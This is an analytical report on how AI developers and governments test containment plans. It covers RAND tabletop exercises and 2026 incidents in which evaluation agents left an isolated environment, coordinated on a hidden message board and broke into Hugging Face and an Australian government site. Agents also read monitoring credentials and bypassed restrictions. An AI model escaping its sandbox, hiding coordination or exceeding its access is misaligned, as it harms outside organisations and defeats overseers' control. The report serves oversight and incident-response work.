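In all four runs of the RAND scenario, players tried to work out who had launched the attack, because the right response depended on the attacker. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that would call for preparations in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might want China in an international coalition. If the attacker was an AI agent that nobody controlled, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks. Players therefore wanted the government to get better at attributing AI-enabled attacks.

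RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first half and invited players to discuss who it was, so it is not surprising that they worried about attribution. Smith and colleagues report that players responded to the uncertainty by looking for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

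For an AI developer, even more of the early response is the same whatever the cause. A large unexplained transfer may come from a badly configured backup, an intruder with stolen credentials or the developer's own agent. In each case, the on-call engineer can close the connection and save the evidence. The cause starts to matter when she decides what else to stop. If it was an intruder, she needs to find out which employees' accounts he has used. If it was the agent, other copies of the same model may do the same, including any that the security team is using to analyse the logs.

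A containment plan can start with the steps that don't depend on the cause of an alert and mark the point where somebody has to decide what the cause was. Running exercises in which the same alert has several different causes will show whether the steps are in the right order.

### Authority over a developer

The government had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, and now had to deal with the consequences. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a governance failure and accepting the political and economic harm of damaging a strategic asset. Officials also had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model themselves, so they relied on risk assessments from the developer, which had an interest in the result.

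In the second half, the organisers introduced a competing model with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer did not help with this model.

In every run, US players wanted to shut down dangerous machines and cut off vulnerable infrastructure, but they were unsure which systems were at risk and whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. The government would need help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them abroad. In the two runs that considered what could have been done beforehand, players also discussed the security and civil rights risks of building shutdown switches into so many products.

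These exercises don't establish whether the governments would have had the legal authority to act, because players were responding to a fictional crisis over a couple of turns and weren't checking statutes. The European exercises drew attention to whether officials would be willing to use whatever authority they had, and the American ones to whether officials had the means to act.

A developer can reproduce the FlowGPT dilemma in an internal exercise. The organiser makes the suspect model the company's flagship and sets the scenario in the week of its release, when executives have promised it to customers and suspending it would be most embarrassing. In an inject, the team that trained the model could then assure everyone that the alert is harmless. That team probably understands the model best, but it also has the most to lose from a suspension. If the plan doesn't say whether the engineer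 may act against the team's advice, the organiser has found a decision that the plan assigns to no one.

### The plans that participants missed

Players in the RAND exercises wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and indicated that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. At the simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, participant Peter Huang said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events in the scenario. He added that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover them all.

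It is quite possible that no such plan exists, but these exercises can't confirm that. Of the 50 players in the RAND exercises, 33 were analysts at RAND or other organisations, and only 17 were current or former government officials. RAND also required no preparation, so players had no need to look up what plans their agencies already had. Finding out whether a plan exists requires a search, and any plan found would then have to be tested with people to see whether it works.

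RAND's method also makes a list of gaps almost inevitable. The researchers wanted to learn which capabilities and playbooks (written response plans) players wished they had, and notetakers recorded both those that players requested and those that their discussion implied. Even a well-prepared country would probably have produced a list, though perhaps a shorter one. Smith and colleagues appropriately call their report an initial view. The Institute for Security and Technology writes more confidently that its simulation "made one thing clear", but it concludes only that current response models "may not be equipped" for AI-driven threats.

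The table separates participants' opinions from what observers could have seen in the room.

| Gap | What participants said | What the exercise demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Governments should agree on triggers beforehand (Shamir and colleagues) | Officials without triggers spent time debating what they faced |
| Attribution | The government needs to identify attackers faster (Smith and colleagues) | Players chose incompatible responses to different culprits |
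| Authority | Acting against a state-backed developer carries a high political cost (Shamir and colleagues) | The cost weighed on officials' discussions, but nobody tested their legal powers |
| Response plan | The United States has not prepared one (Smith and colleagues) | Players had no plan in front of them |

### The assumption that three groups left unspoken

In the second half of every run of the RAND exercise, players recommended responses that would require large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Players in one run pointed out that the usual ways of communicating would be unreliable, because the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Of RAND's results, this is the most like a fault in a written plan. The report doesn't credit any of the other three groups with raising the problem, although their responses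 depended just as much on communication.

This is a case of unchecked reliance, and it shows how easily capable people can agree on a response that depends on something the scenario has already taken away. It also shows the risk of holding an exercise only once. If one group in four notices a problem, a single run has a 25% chance of finding it, and eight runs have about a 90% chance. Four groups are too few to estimate the real rate, but a developer that holds one tabletop and finds no fault in its communications shouldn't conclude that there is none.

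The groups also differed greatly in experience. All 11 members of the fourth were current or former officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues usually report how many groups raised an issue but not which ones, so readers cannot tell whether government experience helped anyone notice the problem.

A method that takes less work might have found it too. Someone listing the facts that a response relies on, as an organiser does before a walkthrough, would soon write down "we can reach the companies by phone" and ask what happens if this is false. That takes one person an afternoon, whereas each RAND run needed at least ten players for two hours. The result therefore supports checking assumptions systematically more than tabletops in particular.

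### From national crises to one company's plan

RAND may soon produce more direct evidence about written plans. Smith and colleagues say future exercises might give players ready-made playbooks to criticise. The series has also grown. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. With ten groups, RAND could ask five to read a playbook and list its faults, and five to use it during the scenario. This would be a small version of the missing experiment on whether stepping through an event finds faults that reading misses.

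In the meantime, developers can borrow the two-turn structure of the RAND and European exercises. In the European version, the second turn removed the leverage officials had in the first. To test a containment plan, the first turn could involve a model that runs only on the developer's machines, where the on-call engineer can suspend it. In the second, an outside company could report what appears to be a copy of the model on computers the developer doesn't control. Suspending the original would no longer solve the problem, so participants would have to find the plan's clauses on who warns other companies, who calls the government and what evidence the developer shares. Many plans will probably have fewer clauses for the second turn than for the first.

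The results are less directly useful, because national officials deciding how to respond to a worldwide cyberattack need different information and powers from an engineer deciding whether to stop a training run. The Institute for Security and Technology's scenario began inside an AI laboratory, but even there, the institute's only examples of the roles people played are government agencies and foreign actors such as China. None of these accounts is an after-action report on a developer's own controls. They don't record whether a particular engineer had the authority to suspend a model, how long she took to decide or which clause of the plan failed.

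Developers may hold such exercises privately, and they have good reason not to publish a detailed list of weaknesses. They could still publish how many scenarios they ran, how many findings of each type they made and how many repairs passed a retest. For example, a developer could report that it ran 12 scenarios, found nine missing responses and four decisions with no assigned owner, and has repaired and retested ten of these 13 problems. This would give an attacker very little help, and it would give outsiders more evidence about how well exercises test containment plans than any published account from 2024 to 2026.

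## Incident reports from 2026 read as tests of containment plans

A real incident tests a containment plan whether or not anyone has rehearsed it, so a detailed incident report can partly stand in for the after-action reports that developers don't publish. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, released on 26 August 2026, is useful here because it gives times for what staff noticed and how they responded, in places to the minute.

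OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They began leaving messages for each other on it, and unauthorised traffic began to pass through it to the internet. An internal research model was responsible for most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part.

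OpenAI mentions an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its report but doesn't reproduce the plan's clauses. Outsiders can only go through the report date by date, looking for answers to the questions an exercise facilitator would ask. If an answer is missing, the plan may have lacked one, or OpenAI may have left it out of the report.

### From the first sighting to the last shutdown

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw and did | Question for a walkthrough | Answer in OpenAI's report |
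|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date a team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access | Which signals must the team escalate, and to whom? | None |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop | Who may stop an evaluation? | Staff gave advice, but OpenAI names nobody with the decision right |
| 5 July | Responders found a serious compromise of the package server and took it offline | Who has to hear about this, and what must they learn? | The responsible leaders did not grasp what the messages meant |
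| 7 July | Evaluations resumed | Who approves a restart, and on what evidence? | No role or criterion |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | Which monitor covers this run? | OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not |
| 19 July | An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37 | How does someone stop every run, and how long does it take? | OpenAI is now developing a tool for this |
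| 20 July | Responders linked the activity to Hugging Face and told the company | Who warns an outside party, and by when? | OpenAI did so that day, but cites no rule |
| 23–29 July | Staff reported the model family shut down, then found another copy running | How does anyone know that the last copy has stopped? | None |

The team could have acted on the first sighting without predicting a break-in. The agents were not supposed to have internet access in those runs, so the team had already seen a limit fail. A trigger such as "any internet traffic from a run that should have none" would have started a response. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did with its observation, but it acknowledges in its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

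On 27 June, responders correctly traced a port sweep alert to an ExploitGym run. In a port sweep, a machine checks other machines for open network ports. The responders also found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still wrongly advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't identify whom they advised or say whether that person could have overruled them.

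The reasons for the advice are missing too. Perhaps a port sweep looks normal in a test of hacking ability. If so, the staff needed a clause that separates attacks within a test's scope from all others, such as "the on-call engineer stops any run that scans a machine outside its assigned target".

The next warning came when the package server failed late on 4 July. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. By 6 July they had taken it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and told the software's maker about the flaw. This was a quick and thorough response to a hacked server. But the leaders responsible for it either did not know that agents had built a message board or did not see why it mattered, although other OpenAI staff had connected the board to an evaluation eight days earlier.

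The restart on 7 July was therefore based on incomplete information. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, dates the first runs it examined to about 21:00 UTC that evening. OpenAI's log records agents reaching the public internet again at 00:06, about three hours later.

OpenAI made no decisions about the break-in itself because it didn't know about it. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, about a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's investigation eventually found the name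 of OpenAI's package server, so each company had evidence that the other needed.

The alert of 19 July came at 05:03 on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Responders began stopping runs five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. The other two alerts also came on weekends, on Saturday 27 June and on Sunday 5 July, the day after a US public holiday. OpenAI doesn't attribute the delay to the timing, and its on-call staff may have been awake and at their desks. But a company that holds all its tabletop exercises on weekday mornings hasn't tested its response at the times when these alerts arrived.

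In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), former CISA director Chris Krebs suggests that any organisation should be able to answer whether it can spot an AI operating in its network and whether it can shut that AI down fast. OpenAI's staff spotted the agents in May, June and July, but shutting them down took much longer. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload of the model family was stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. A "suspend the model" clause depends on a complete list of where copies run.

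### What a discussion could have exposed

Some of these failures were visible in the organisation's rules or lack of rules, but others were hidden in software, where discussion would not have found them.

| Failure | What could plausibly have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Unclear authority to stop a run or approve a restart | Discussion |
| No trigger for agents that message each other or reach the internet | Discussion |
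| One team's observations did not reach another | Discussion with both teams in the room |
| Monitors did not cover these evaluations | Discussion to raise the question, a check of the settings to answer it |
| No quick way to stop every run of one evaluation | Discussion to raise the question, a live drill to time the answer |
| Incomplete list of the model's running copies | Discussion to raise the question, a search of the systems to answer it |
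| Unknown flaws in the package server | Technical testing |
| Training that rewarded agents for probing their environment | Technical review of training runs |

Two people at a desk could find the discussion failures by asking who makes each decision. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Companies don't usually promise to clarify rules that are already clear, so this is fair evidence that the answers were at least uncertain in July. Security practitioners drew a similar lesson. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) advises companies to define when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, and to update their response exercises to cover agents that pursue a legitimate goal in an unintended way.

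The lost information would have been harder to catch. Someone reading the plan alone wouldn't know that one team had seen a message board in May and another in June. A tabletop exercise might have revealed this, but only if the facilitator had invited both teams and asked whether anyone had seen agents communicate, and if someone had then mentioned an oddity from weeks before.

No discussion would have found the flaws in the package server, because nobody knew about them. Technical testing is the right method for finding such flaws, but it can miss them too. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, and the agents still got out by combining several of the flaws. A walkthrough can still test what happens after the isolation fails, with an inject such as "the network log shows a test machine loading a public website".

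A discussion could reveal that staff had no tool for stopping the runs, but only a drill could show whether an existing tool reached every run. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so stopping them one at a time was impractical.

The UK AI Security Institute responded faster when it found unsanctioned activity during its own tests of an OpenAI model on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. The institute may have had far fewer runs to stop, so the response times don't show which organisation had the better plan, but an hour is a useful target for a drill.

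### The advantage of knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. This is a serious objection to everything in the last two tables, because their author already knew which alerts mattered.

When the June alert came, OpenAI's staff didn't know what would happen in July. The report covers the alert because of what happened later, and doesn't say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Suppose the on-call staff saw 200 such alerts a month, and one of them preceded a break-in. Stopping the run every time would mean 199 needless suspensions, which would cost about $1.2 million a month at the $6,000 each assumed in the worked example. If there were only five such alerts a month, and one still preceded a break-in, letting the run continue would look much worse.

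Even specialists in these risks did not foresee the attack. One of the outside investigators, surprised by it in August, wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It would be unfair to expect an on-call engineer to have foreseen it in June.

The exercise is fairer if the questions are ones an organiser would ask in any scenario and the answers use only what staff knew on the day. "Who may stop this run?", "Who approves the restart?" and "How will we know if it happens again?" all meet these conditions. The last question is behind the harshest criticism in IANS's article. Jake Williams, one of IANS's experts, argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the package server and failed to add monitoring that would catch the next attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". His factual point has some support, because the next alert in OpenAI's log came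 more than 11 days after agents regained internet access on 8 July. Whether it was negligence depends on what the team considered and rejected, which OpenAI hasn't described.

Asking on 17 July whether OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face fails the first test, because few organisers would have thought of that question before this incident. It is still an excellent question, and it belongs in the next exercise.

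OpenAI seems undecided on how much to blame its staff. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the companion post, published the same day, it writes that they "should have" done so.

A second difficulty would remain even without hindsight. On 27 June people considered stopping the run and decided not to. If the plan had given the on-call engineer clear authority, she might have made the same choice. Even the "must" in the worked example's rewritten clause 6 might not have changed this, because it applies only to alerts that the engineer can't explain. The responders could explain this one, since they knew which run had caused it and roughly what the agents were doing.

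A blind replay would measure how much of this is hindsight. OpenAI could mix the June alert with nine harmless ones from the same month, remove the dates, and show all ten to on-call engineers from other companies. Half of the engineers would also get a one-page list of triggers. If nearly everyone lets the June run continue, the staff made an ordinary decision. If the engineers with the list stop that run and few others, a written trigger would probably have helped. The share of harmless runs they stop would give the list's false-alarm rate.

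### What METR could check

OpenAI wrote the main account of its own conduct, so an outside check matters. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. These findings support OpenAI's account of the break-in and its scale.

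They support its account of the decisions much less. METR concentrated on 7–13 July, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs. METR mostly relays what OpenAI told it about the outage, the rebuilt server and the approval to restart, and it saw the record of only one agent from before the rebuild. The account of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, but it could have left out others.

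METR also acknowledges that it had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and that those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It noticed no deliberate deception in the agents' analysis but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the removals marked in the text.

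METR observed that at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply but didn't end. OpenAI's log shows agents downloading Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on 13 July, almost a day later.

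This was an accidental trial of a partial shutdown. It suggests that stopping the runs would have worked, but that stopping only most of them would not have been enough. If a plan measures success by the number of workloads stopped, the response could appear to be going very well while the remaining few keep running.

### Running the repairs through the same dates

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to more training runs and evaluations. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the paged teams can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also says it will set triggers for escalation and clarify who has the authority to make decisions.

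| Date | Repair that would apply | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Escalation trigger for agents that get round a limit or communicate without permission | The team has to report what it saw |
| 27 June | Pause unless the alert is a false alarm | Uncertain, because it depends on what "false alarm" means |
| 7 July | Decision right for approving a restart | Somebody answers for the restart, but OpenAI has published no criteria |
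| 8–10 July | Monitoring of these evaluations | A page before the break-in, by OpenAI's estimate |
| 19 July | Both 30-minute limits | A pause by 13:03 instead of 17:37 |
| 29 July | Tool for finding and halting evaluations | Helps only if it can also find copies that run outside evaluations |

If the limits had applied to the 12:03 alert on 19 July, staff would have received the notification by 12:33 and paused the activity by 13:03. That is four hours and 34 minutes before responders began stopping runs, and 100 minutes before agents read the stored secrets. The limits may not cover this alert, however, because OpenAI describes them for its monitors of agents' reasoning, and the alert came from an ordinary security tool.

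It also assumes somebody knows what to pause. OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only after investigating. At 13:03 the responders might have known that something was misusing the package server's credentials, but not which evaluation it came from. They would have had to choose between pausing everything that used the server and missing the deadline. A plan can settle this in advance by making the broad pause the default and letting staff release workloads as they clear them.

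None of this would have helped Hugging Face, because the agents had entered its systems eight days earlier. To prevent that, wider monitoring would have mattered more than shorter deadlines. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. With that much warning, even the five-and-a-half-hour response of 19 July would have been fast enough.

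The claim deserves some caution because OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. If the current version includes those improvements, a test on the July records will overstate how well it would detect the next incident, which may look different.

The June alert shows that the new rule is ambiguous about what counts as a false alert. If it means only a mistake by the monitor, the teams have to pause the run, because the port sweep was real. But someone could also call an alert false when the activity is real and appears harmless, which may have been how the on-call staff saw the sweep at the time. The teams would then let the run continue, as they did before. One more sentence would fix this, for example "an alert is false only if the activity did not occur or the task's instructions permit it".

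### The page that nobody answers

OpenAI allows half an hour to rule out a false alarm, which works only if someone answers the page. In its August report, the company said it was still building a system that ends an evaluation when the people it pages don't respond "within a short period of time". Until that system works, the evaluation will continue if an engineer sleeps through an alert at 05:03 on a Sunday and no deputy steps in. The invented developer's second run ended with the same gap, so an unanswered page is a natural inject for any developer that adopts a similar rule.

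Disagreement could cause as much delay as silence. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to judge whether an alert is false, and gives paged responders the option to end an experiment. If the research team is sure an alert is harmless and the security team isn't, the published rule doesn't make clear whose judgement counts as conclusive. A facilitator can test the rule by giving the two teams different evidence.

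The agents also had access to the monitoring tool's credentials. OpenAI plans overlapping controls and tests of whether its monitors still work, but an exercise should include a period when staff can't trust their alerts. Someone then has to decide whether to stop all runs because the monitors might be compromised, with no alert to confirm it. US agencies have since advised developers to write shutdown policies for such cases.

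A restart clause also needs to do more than name who decides. In July the responders had closed the routes they knew about, and a manager with clear authority to decide might have approved the restart on that basis. A stronger clause would require the manager to ask every team that had investigated the same evaluation what it had found, and to run a small number of agents under close watch before launching tens of thousands. Asking the other teams would probably have brought the June investigation to the leaders' attention, and would have taken only a few messages.

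OpenAI lists notifying affected parties among the decisions that need an owner, but its August report sets no deadline for doing so, and the law may not set one either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and the research model behind most of this break-in was never put on the market.

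### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Other developers had the same kind of incident with a simpler cause. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic traced its case to misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, at least 13 weeks after the earliest one.

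A misconfigured test is a clear example of relying on an unchecked assumption, here that the targets are practice machines. An engineer can test it by checking before each run which addresses the test environment can reach.

That check would probably help more with Anthropic's problem than with OpenAI's. Anyone who looks can find a wrong setting, but even the company that made OpenAI's package server didn't know about its flaws. Developers should therefore treat a walkthrough's list of assumptions as a list of tests to run, starting with the easiest.

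### The email to Australia

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it found the link. It took much longer to tell the Australian government about an agent that had entered a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

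| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the website | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the site | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's security team finds the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The prime minister's office and national security officials know | About 19 September | 8 days |

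According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, the Australian government counts 84 days from first access, on 18 June in American time zones, to OpenAI's notice. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

The first 54 days were a monitoring failure. OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past runs, and a clause about warning outside parties can't help until someone has noticed the incident. In a walkthrough, the facilitator would have to ask which alert would show that an agent had entered a government website. The organiser would then pass the question to someone who could test the monitors.

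OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That is reasonable before accusing one's own agent of a break-in, but it needn't delay a first warning. A containment plan could require the duty director to phone the affected organisation within 24 hours of a credible finding and say what remains unconfirmed. Services Australia could then have checked its own logs while OpenAI investigated.

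How OpenAI classifies an event may also affect how quickly it discloses it. In a separate case, its agents used a German wiki to get around restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI treated the wiki case as misaligned model behaviour and the Hugging Face attack as a traditional security incident, which it disclosed the next day. A website's owner has the same interest in a warning under either label, so a plan that sends the two kinds of event to different teams should give both teams the same duty to warn.

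OpenAI has since published a framework for reporting such behaviour. It puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" and intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware interprets this as allowing delay for security reasons. Delaying publication can make sense while the affected organisation repairs its systems, but only if that organisation already knows about the incident. An exercise should test the private warning and the public notice as separate steps, each with its own deadline.

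The email shows how an organisation can comply with a clause without achieving its purpose. OpenAI sent it at 2:42 am to an address where the public reports security problems. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, conceded that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Anyone comparing OpenAI's actions with a plan that says "notify the affected party" would have marked the step as done.

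A tabletop exercise for OpenAI's staff alone would probably have missed this, because none of them would have known how Services Australia handles its mail. Inviting someone who receives such reports would have helped, much as CISA's first exercise helped companies and officials learn whom to call. For the many organisations a developer can't invite, the clause can count a warning as given only when a named person has acknowledged it, and require a phone call if nobody does within a few hours.

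That change would have saved little more than a day in September and perhaps some of the eight days that followed. A deadline for the first warning could have saved about four weeks. The rest of the delay, up to 54 of roughly 92 days, came before OpenAI had recorded the incident.

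## What AI developers and governments disclose, advise and require

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most severe risks from its models, two and a half years before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework said that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that advises OpenAI's leadership, would call for safety drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis".

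OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" by practising default responses to foreseeable scenarios. It also wanted to work out how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". The second aim is more interesting because testing software can't show whether an engineer would suspend the flagship model in the week of its release.

OpenAI's commitment to drills was weak as written. The yearly interval was only a recommendation, and OpenAI didn't specify what a drill consisted of, who had to attend or what would happen to the findings, so an hour's conversation once a year would have met the commitment.

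### From drills to red-teaming

OpenAI's commitment to safety drills lasted 16 months. The tenth item in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI says it was shifting its attention to continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work, which it calls more durable.

There is a reasonable case for this, because a yearly drill tests the company as it was that day, and OpenAI was releasing models more and more often. Red-teaming can also be automated, and has since become very fast. Anthropic, in the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, compares an automated red-teaming system with human bug hunters at testing the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks to months.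 Tabletop exercises can't be sped up like that, because the participants are people with other jobs.

But red-teaming doesn't cover how people respond after a filter fails, and several of OpenAI's problems in July 2026 involved that response. If OpenAI had held drills as often as was recommended in 2023, it would have held at least one in the 15 months between the revision and the break-in. Whether that drill would have helped depends on its scenario. One about a dangerous chatbot answer would probably have taught the evaluation team nothing useful.

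OpenAI's 2025 framework still mentions tests that involve people. Its examples of evidence for good oversight include studies showing that people with the relevant expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Such a study would come close to a live drill, but OpenAI presents the examples as illustrations and doesn't commit to running any of them.

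In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. It outlines the company's unpublished incident response plan, which has procedures for deciding whether an event is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. OpenAI doesn't mention drills or exercises in the framework. The company says it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" after an incident, so that review is optional.

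Since July, OpenAI has mostly extended the approach it chose in 2025. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes teams of its strongest models that continuously test whether its research environment keeps them offline. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident to its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay doesn't test how people respond to an alert, but the same article has better evidence on this from a real incident in September, when a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes after it fired.

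### "Preparedness exercises"

In October 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). Anthropic declined to comment.

The spokesperson's description fits a tabletop, since the teams discuss scenarios and nothing suggests that they stop a live system. It isn't clear what the scenarios are about. The article covers how AI executives are preparing for a public and political backlash after a catastrophe, and Curi reports that this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. An exercise on the backlash would test what the company tells lawmakers and might never address who closes a connection.

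It is also unclear how the statement relates to the earlier documents. OpenAI may have continued its drills at a lower priority since 2025, or restarted them after the break-in. The spokesperson may also have meant something different from the safety drills of 2023. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. That revision could settle the question, and would be a natural place for a firm commitment to exercises.

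### Other developers

Anthropic's roadmap would be a good place for a commitment to run drills or tabletop exercises. It contains public goals, most with deadlines, and a log of what the company has finished, postponed or dropped. As of 19 October 2026, none of the goals is a drill or tabletop exercise. The closest is a plan to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. This could make an alert more likely, but Anthropic would still need people who know how to respond.

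Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers eight ways a model might sabotage an organisation, including by copying itself out of the company or running inside it without permission. These would make good exercise scenarios. Anthropic rates the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". A containment plan also needs to address what the on-call engineer would see first in each case and what she is allowed to do about it, which a risk rating doesn't cover.

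In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, checked eight developers for public plans to control a misaligned model. It found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. At Google DeepMind it found an early sketch without technical details. The passages the institute quotes cover when to monitor a model's reasoning, but not who responds to an alert.

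The eighth company, the Chinese developer Z.ai, is the only one whose entry mentions a drill. Z.ai had no public plan either, but in its answers to the institute's survey it reported at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months. It also reported a written emergency plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.

These are good criteria because each has a yes-or-no answer that an auditor could check in an afternoon. Naming a commander settles who can make at least one decision, and a roster provides cover on weekends like those when OpenAI's alerts arrived. The criteria don't establish whether the drill found anything. Z.ai's answers are also self-reported, and outsiders can't check them against its plan because Z.ai hasn't published it.

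Z.ai also reported that it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. That may be quick enough when a chatbot has started giving bad advice, but in the worked example a full copy of the weights left the network in 83 minutes. A developer therefore needs separate deadlines for correcting a model's behavior and for stopping its weights from leaving the network.

### What silence shows

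More developers may exercise their plans than these documents show. OpenAI left exercises out of its 2026 framework but then told a reporter that it holds them, and Z.ai disclosed its drill only because somebody asked.

Companies also have reasons to withhold details. Anthropic removes some from the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers about its protections, though all its full-time employees can read the full text. Legal advice may be another reason. In National Law Review, an attorney advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct incident investigations and after-action reports, which can protect them from disclosure in court. A company that treats its exercise reports the same way is unlikely to publish them.

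A developer's silence about exercises is weak evidence that it doesn't hold them. Suppose that half of all developers test their plans in exercises, that 40% of those say so publicly, and that no developer falsely claims to. Of 100 developers, 20 would mention exercises and 80 would say nothing, but 30 of the silent ones would hold them. Learning that a developer is silent should then lower the estimated probability that it holds exercises from 50% to about 38%. Silence would be much stronger evidence if developers that hold exercises nearly always publicized them, but the record so far suggests that they don't.

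A developer's public claim that it runs exercises also calls for caution, because a company that held one easy tabletop two years ago could truthfully say the same. An outsider would learn more by asking for the date and subject of the developer's last exercise than by asking whether it holds any.

### The US agencies' ten practices

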